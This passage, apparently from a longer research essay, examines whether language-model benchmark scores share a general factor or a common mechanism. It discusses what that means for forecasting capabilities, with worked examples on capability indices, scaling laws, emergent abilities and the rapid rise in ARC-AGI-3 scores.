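A least-squares fit finds all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The scale is arbitrary because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data and rescales the result. The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, which is why forecasters use the index.

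The index assumes a single dimension, so its existence is not evidence for one. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities and that they chose it for simplicity. How well the index fits the scores is more informative. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions had an average $R^2$ of 0.71. The errors differed by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

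Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a PCA of the data behind the index, with missing scores filled in from the most similar models. The first component captured only about half the variance, and all its main weights were positive. The second had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights on understanding video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. This second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It does match the errors that Ho and colleagues found, but they used much the same data.

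### Correlation without a common mechanism

Suppose mathematics and vision depend on entirely separate mechanisms, and more training compute improves both. Four models at each of three levels of compute have these scores in mathematics and vision.

| Compute | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15, 15 | 15, 25 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 |
| Medium | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
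| High | 75, 75 | 75, 85 | 85, 75 | 85, 85 |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between mathematics and vision scores is 0.96, and the first principal component captures 98% of the variance. But within each row, where models have the same level of compute, the correlation is exactly zero, so knowing that a model is good at mathematics doesn't help predict whether it is good at vision.

The overall correlation is higher when the models differ more in average score. If the averages at the three levels were 45, 50 and 55 instead of 20, 50 and 80, with the same differences inside each row, the correlation would fall to 0.40. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in time in the same order. Another covers only models released since December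 2024, which different tests are more likely to rank differently.

The columns may rise because developers collect better data for mathematics, vision and every other commercially important domain at once, rather than because they use more compute. Comparing models trained with equal compute would not remove this confound, since one developer may have better data for everything than another.

Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability determines performance on many tasks that seem unrelated, from a "contingent" world, in which each ability takes separate work and developers choose to do all of it. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

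### Holding size, date or starting point constant

One way to reduce the confound is to subtract the score that a model's size predicts and correlate what remains. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for 4,395 open models on 19 varied reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the correlation but not most of it. The remaining correlation could still come from training data, since models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts and kinds of text.

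Kearns also built a factor model in which size influences the capabilities. In the ordinary analysis, one factor explained 72% of the common variance, while in the new model the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. This split evidently came from the new model's transformation of the scores, which stretched out differences near the top and bottom of the scale, and not from controlling for size. With the transformation alone, and no information about size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%. A similar transformation had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, where it raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The exact share is therefore an unreliable basis for claims about how general capabilities are.

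Many companies no longer publish the size of their models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Both figures come from a three-factor solution, because with one factor the share would always be 100%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. Adjusting for date may also remove too much, since newer models may do better partly because of a real common ability.

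Leaderboards of open models allow a tighter comparison, because many entries are fine-tuned from the same base model and so share its pre-training. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, examined 4,576 models on six benchmarks. The first principal component of the full table of scores captured 76% of the variance. They also ran a separate PCA on the descendants of each of eight base models. The three main components spanned nearly the same space for five of the base models, but clearly different spaces for the other three base models. When they hid some scores of models descended from Qwen2.5-14B, they could predict them more accurately from that family alone than from the whole leaderboard. The correlations across all models therefore describe at least some families poorly.

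### A causal graph of capabilities

Jin and colleagues went on to ask whether improving one capability improves another. They assumed that three hidden capabilities $z$ determine the benchmark scores through a linear map $G$, which is the same for every base model:

$$x = Gz, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j < i} w_{ji}\, z_j + s_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

The second equation describes a causal graph. Each capability depends on earlier ones, with weights $w$, and on an independent source of variation $\varepsilon_i$ of size $s_i$. The weights may differ between base models, but all base models must share the same graph.

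Their method first finds the independent sources for each base model separately. It then tries every order of the sources and looks for the one where a common map $G$ best fits all the base models. Many graphs would fit the scores from a single family, but requiring one map for several families narrows the choice, much as records from a second year helped identify the causal direction in the greenhouse.

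The best fit came from four of the five similar base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, and gave a chain from general ability to instruction following to advanced mathematics. Based on the fitted weights, general ability accounts for only about 14% to 38% of the variance in instruction following among models with the same base. Fine-tuning evidently changes instruction following a lot without changing general ability much.

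To test the second link, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, and measured their accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

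Jin and colleagues regard these results as support for the link, but only the Qwen models improved at mathematics. The graph cannot be used to predict Gemma's result because Gemma was not among the four base models. Llama-3-8B was one of the four, and its fitted weight of 0.27 would imply a gain of roughly 10 points in mathematics from a 38-point gain on IFEval, but its mathematics score did not improve at all.

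Jin and colleagues point out that even the gain in Qwen may come from better answer formatting rather than better mathematical reasoning. That would be a causal effect on the score, but not a shared mechanism for mathematics.

The first link is less stable. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, while the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. The capability names are also imprecise, since the one they call instruction following gives the mathematics benchmark a weight of 0.77, not far below the 0.93 for IFEval. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) objects more generally that such hidden variables may not be causes in the strict sense.

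### Two tests of whether a skill is separate

Zhu mainly asked whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure something that other benchmarks do not. Four of the 12 benchmarks tested such work, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes tasks using a computer's command line. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis, then applied two tests.

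In the structural test, Zhu adjusted for release date and checked whether the four economic benchmarks formed a separate factor. They did not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded mainly on one of them, but the three factors were strongly correlated.

The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, and the 95% interval for the reduction in error excluded zero. More than one dimension therefore helps predict scores, even though the structural test found only one.

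The tests disagree because they have different thresholds. With 96 configurations, a second factor must be fairly large to stand out from random data, whereas a small improvement in prediction can be statistically detectable. The improvement does not show that economic work is a separate skill, because the three factors also predicted most of the other benchmarks better, and the predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three economic benchmarks. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

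### What a general factor implies about representations

A general factor describes differences *between* models, whereas a shared mechanism is a computation *inside* one model, and either can exist without the other. In the table of compute levels, two separate mechanisms produce a nearly perfect general factor. Conversely, suppose every model on a leaderboard used the same neurons for sums and for months, and used them equally well. Disabling those neurons would damage both skills in every model, but the mechanism would add nothing to the correlation between the two benchmarks because it would not vary across models.

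If models differed in how well a shared mechanism worked, the scores that depend on it would rise and fall together. A general factor is therefore compatible with shared representations, and the lack of one would count against a single ability that drives most of the differences between models. But finding a general factor is weak evidence for such an ability, because scale and broad training data would also produce one. Among models that developers have built in similar ways, it does make a few scores enough to estimate many others. Training a model hard in one domain can break this pattern, as with the coding model that gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere.

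Epoch AI suggests distinguishing the deep world from the contingent one by finding a benchmark of something unusual that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average score on the three tests correlated strongly with their average on standard benchmarks ($r = 0.86$). But their scores on one of the tests, a set of visual puzzles about completing patterns of shapes, had almost no correlation with the benchmark average ($r = 0.09$). Both figures are uncertain because the study covered so few models, and outsiders cannot check how many similar puzzles were in the training data.

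## Forecasting tests: what transfer allows one to predict

A general factor lets developers estimate some scores from others, but mainly for models like those already tested. A developer may want three forecasts: how an existing model will score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, how next year's model will score on a current benchmark, and whether next year's model will have a skill that every current model lacks. A mechanism shared between domains would help with all three forecasts but would not be enough for any of them.

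Suppose a model's score in a domain is the product of a shared part, such as how reliably it completes long chains of reasoning, and a local part, such as its knowledge of the subject. Calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B work roughly like this, since the model needs both ordinary addition and a separate step that turns the sum into a month. As an invented example, suppose the shared part rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while each domain's local part stays the same.

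| Domain | Local part | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Law | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Chemistry | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The gains occur together, but the gain in code is nine times the gain in chemistry. If the shared part is 0.8, we can predict only that the model's score on an untested benchmark will be between 0 and 0.8.

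Older models' scores can help forecast the scores of future models. If the shared part quadruples and the local part stays the same, the score also quadruples, so the forecast doesn't require knowing the local part. But this works badly when scores are low. A score of 2% might be one right answer out of 50, and with slightly different luck the model could have got none or three, which would change the forecast from 8% to 0% or 24%. When every model scores zero, there is no nonzero score to multiply, and we can't tell from the scores which part is missing.

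Sharing can also make progress more abrupt. Suppose the shared part stays at 0.02 while developers raise the local part for code from 0.1 to 0.9. The score for code rises only from 0.2% to 1.8%. If the shared part then rises to 0.8, the score jumps to 72% in code and in every other domain where the local part is 0.9. If each domain depended on its own mechanism, the jumps would probably come at different times and the average score would rise more steadily.

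### Scores on untested benchmarks

Ho and colleagues reported an average $R^2$ of 0.71 for their capability index, but this measures how well the index fits the scores used to build it, so it does not test prediction. They ran a better test with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people take to do them. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest.

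The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.85. Using only GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath gave 0.97, higher than the index, but only about ten models had both scores. Errors also look smaller on a logarithmic scale. In the fitted formula, an error of 0.1 in capability, about a tenth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, changes the predicted time horizon by about 45%. The split was random, so the test models came from the same period as the others, which makes them easier to predict than later models.

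Zhu predicted scores on each benchmark of economically useful work from the other 11, with similar success. In both tests, however, other models' scores on the target benchmark were available to show how it related to general capability. Epoch AI likewise fits a curve from its index to the expected score on each benchmark, which is possible only after some models have been tested on that benchmark.

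One can instead predict a model's performance from the content of the questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, which rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of a particular science. Comparing a model's results with these ratings gives a profile of its abilities. A separately trained predictor uses the demands of a new question to estimate the chance that the model will answer it correctly.

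The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models, from Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. For new questions from familiar tasks, the AUROC, a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance, averaged 0.82. For new tasks it averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.73 to 0.85. The small loss on new tasks suggests that much of what makes a question hard is not specific to its subject. But the team's essay does not compare these results with those of a simpler predictor, such as question length, so it doesn't show how much the 18 ratings add. AUROC also measures only how well a predictor orders the questions, so a predictor with a high AUROC could still be wrong about a model's total score.

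### Scores of future models

Standard scaling laws predict performance from the amount of compute, data or parameters. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, go through benchmark scores instead. As Kearns describes them, they first compress the scores of many existing models into a few capabilities $s$, then predict the score on a further task by

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w^\top s + a)$$

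where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index, and $w$ and $a$ are fitted to the task. Within a family of models, capabilities grow with scale at a rate that the whole family shares. The researchers fitted the law to weaker models and predicted stronger ones, and their predictions were more accurate than those from compute or parameter counts.

Such extrapolation is sensitive to small errors at the bottom of the curve. Suppose two weak models have capabilities of 0.5 and 1.0 and score 5% and 12%. The curve through these scores predicts 70% for a future model with a capability of 2.5. On a test of 100 questions, two fewer right answers from the second model would lower its score to 10% and the prediction to 51%.

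*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) drops the assumption that progress follows an S-shaped curve, because accuracy on some tasks levels off or falls as models grow. It trains a neural network to continue a task's accuracy curve from earlier accuracies and the model's loss on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, this method had a mean absolute error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws, a reasonable baseline. However, it needs the early part of the curve, so it is of little use for predicting a skill that has not begun to appear.

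*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) predicts the best performance models can attain instead of the average trend. It also cites evidence that training models on the test tasks can make their performance look more predictable. Accurate forecasts may therefore partly reflect developers preparing for the same benchmarks year after year rather than transfer.

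Extrapolating the general trend has worked fairly well, at least for the average. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models had gained about 0.55 units of capability per year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They also tested a forecast from September 2024, which they chose because it was the hardest moment to forecast from. Extending the trend from that date would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year, because developers then made a major change in how they train models and began to release reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

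### Extrapolating reinforcement-learning curves

Forecasts of a single training run can be checked much sooner. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested two formulas for the score $R$ after an amount of compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$$R(C) = R_0 + k \log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the score before training. The first formula, the log-sigmoid law, levels off at a ceiling $A$, while the log-linear law adds the same number of points with every doubling of compute. The other constants are fitted. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics with some code, and fitted both laws to the scores. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute, and compared the new scores with the fitted curves.

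Up to step 200, the two laws fitted almost equally well, with an $R^2$ between about 0.85 and 0.99 on individual benchmarks. Their predictions for later steps can differ considerably. For the mixed run on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the two laws with their published constants give 45% and 44% at 4,000 GPU-hours. At 8,000 GPU-hours, the log-linear law gives 52% and the log-sigmoid law gives 46%.

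The log-linear law predicted scores better in the run on mathematics alone. In the mixed run, scores began to level off, so its predictions were increasingly too high and the other law did better. Adding 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematics problems was enough to change which law predicted better, and nobody could have chosen the right one from the fit alone.

Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and less so for code and planning. Because the first run contained no code or planning problems, this is direct evidence that its effect on other domains was harder to predict than its effect on its own. Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out that earlier tests of such laws had used only new problems from the training distribution, which makes forecasting look easier than it is. They plot the extrapolations but don't list the errors, so the difference between domains is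 hard to quantify.

The fitted ceilings are even less dependable than the curves. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the fitted ceiling in the mixed run was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. The strategy-selection theory in the same paper supports both laws only as approximations over a limited range, so it doesn't justify trusting either one far beyond the data.

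### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, especially when it seems to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues collected many examples in 2022. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the metric. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability $p$. The chance of a fully correct answer is $p^5$, which goes from 3% to 17% to 59% as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The same improvement would therefore look more sudden on a test that requires the whole answer than on one that gives credit for each digit.

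Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, identify another possible source of jumps. Loss depends on the probability of the correct token, but a model that always outputs its most likely token is right only if the correct token ranks first. If the correct token rises from 30% to 34% while the most likely wrong token falls from 36% to 32%, the output changes from wrong to right, though neither probability has moved much. Yue and colleagues found that the rank of the correct token improves with model size according to a regular law across four model families.

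These arguments weaken the claim that abilities appear with no earlier progress, but the jump still matters, since someone who needs a working program gains little from one that is 90% correct. A gradual measure helps with forecasting only if it is found before the ability appears. That is much harder than finding one afterwards, when everyone knows which ability to measure. Observational scaling laws provide some evidence that such a measure can be found in advance, because they predicted some of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list from the results of weaker models.

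Changing the metric also cannot remove every jump. If the shared part in the earlier example improves suddenly, even a graduated score rises suddenly in every domain that depends on it. Looking inside the model may then help. For example, in the calendar questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, the addition step had often worked, so improving the other step alone could raise the score quickly.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 79% in eight months

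The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a good test case because nearly all the progress happened within a few months. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting, which amounts to learning how a small world responds to interventions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, describes the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If people typically need $h$ actions to complete a level and the model needs $a$, its score for that level is

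$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap. Twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and five times as many earns 4%. The official test stops a model that exceeds five times the human number.

In March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The record rose to 7.8% and then 30.2% in July, and to 62.7% with the standard setup in September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the same setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka".

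The squared score probably explains little of this. Squaring would make the score of a model that gradually became more efficient rise slowly at first and then steeply. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern, in which a frontier model that has worked out a game's rules generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. Such a model's score would be nearly the same without squaring. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to solve the games, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

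#### What general trends could have predicted

Ho and colleagues' formula shows why the timing was hard to predict. To go from 0.5% to 79% on a benchmark with slope $\alpha$, a model needs a capability gain of $6.6/\alpha$. If capability grows by 0.55 units per year, that rise would take six years on a benchmark with a slope of 2. The same rise in eight months would require a slope of about 18, or much faster general progress. With every score at 0.5% or below, nobody could estimate the slope. Ho and colleagues note that their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. A general trend could therefore support a forecast that models would eventually master ARC-AGI-3, but not a forecast of when.

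Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, were not much help for prediction either. It also tests whether a model can discover abstract rules, but from fixed examples instead of games. These scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
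| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet and Inkling are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Both benchmarks may well require the same ability to infer rules, but ARC-AGI-3's games also require exploration, memory and planning. The table overstates the contrast somewhat, because ARC Prize does not state which test setup produced each score.

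#### The test setup

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a second setup that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. At the "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages from long games. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the older messages.

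Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised the same model's score to 95.35% with a program that makes it write each game's rules as code, test them against what happens, and plan with them. They reran any game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the total. The program may also suit the public games better than others. This is a concern because, in ARC Prize's own experiments with one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

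By July, a model that scored 7.8% on the official test could already play many of the public games well with help from an outside program. As in the earlier example, the program supplied a part that the model lacked or could not use in the official setup. Part of the later jump therefore came from a delay in measuring what models could already do. But the setup can't explain the whole jump, since scores with the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 79%.

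#### Targeted training

Training on similar games could explain some of the remaining rise. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. For example, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours used in those benchmarks, although the prompt did not mention the colours. A developer can also generate huge numbers of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones.

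To make special preparation harder for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 games and designed the 110 private ones to differ from them. That guards against memorised solutions, but not against training on thousands of other games in the same format. Such preparation can be very effective. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning open-source entry in the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, close to the best general models with the standard setup.

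On the other side, The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's lead in July to better logical reasoning, which improved its exploration and planning. GPT-6 Astra also wrote compact rules for each game in its own notation, which could equally result from working out the game instead of recalling it or from practice on similar games. A better test would be to give the same models an interactive benchmark in a completely different format before developers had time to train for it. If the models also did much better than their predecessors on that benchmark, transfer would be the more likely explanation.

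### Forecasting the average and forecasting a particular skill

Those who think broad transfer makes progress forecastable can point out that capability indices rise steadily and that a few benchmarks can predict scores on others. Averages are also smoother than the individual scores they combine. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' runs, the average over five benchmarks followed its fitted curve more closely than some of the individual benchmarks followed theirs.

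Averaging, however, works best when errors are independent. If forecasts for 25 domains each have a typical error of 10 points and the errors are unrelated, the typical error of the average is 2 points. But if all the errors come from misjudging one shared mechanism, they point in the same direction, and the average is also off by 10 points. Widespread sharing would therefore make it easier to estimate some of an existing model's scores from its others, but it could make forecasts for future models miss by more. The arrival of reasoning models was a mild example of a surprise shared across domains.

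The opposing view is that each dangerous or useful skill needs its own test. Uneven post-training results support this view, since training on the same mathematics problems improved Qwen's planning but damaged its tool use, whereas Gemma got better at tool use and worse at planning. The ADeLe Team adds that factor analysis explains only differences between models, so an ability that nearly all of them lack will not appear as a factor. An index built from current models may therefore contain no information about the skill that matters most in the future. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index score despite being very capable in its own domain, so a low score is not evidence that a model lacks a particular dangerous skill.

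The case for measuring a skill directly is stronger when a decision depends on that skill alone, but evaluators have to make a serious attempt to elicit it. In July, a developer who relied on ARC-AGI-3's official setup would have greatly underestimated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do in the public games. Knowing which skills share a mechanism could help evaluators decide what to measure and when. If earlier experiments have found that code and another skill depend on the same mechanism, a sudden improvement at code is a reason to test the other skill immediately instead of waiting for its next scheduled test.
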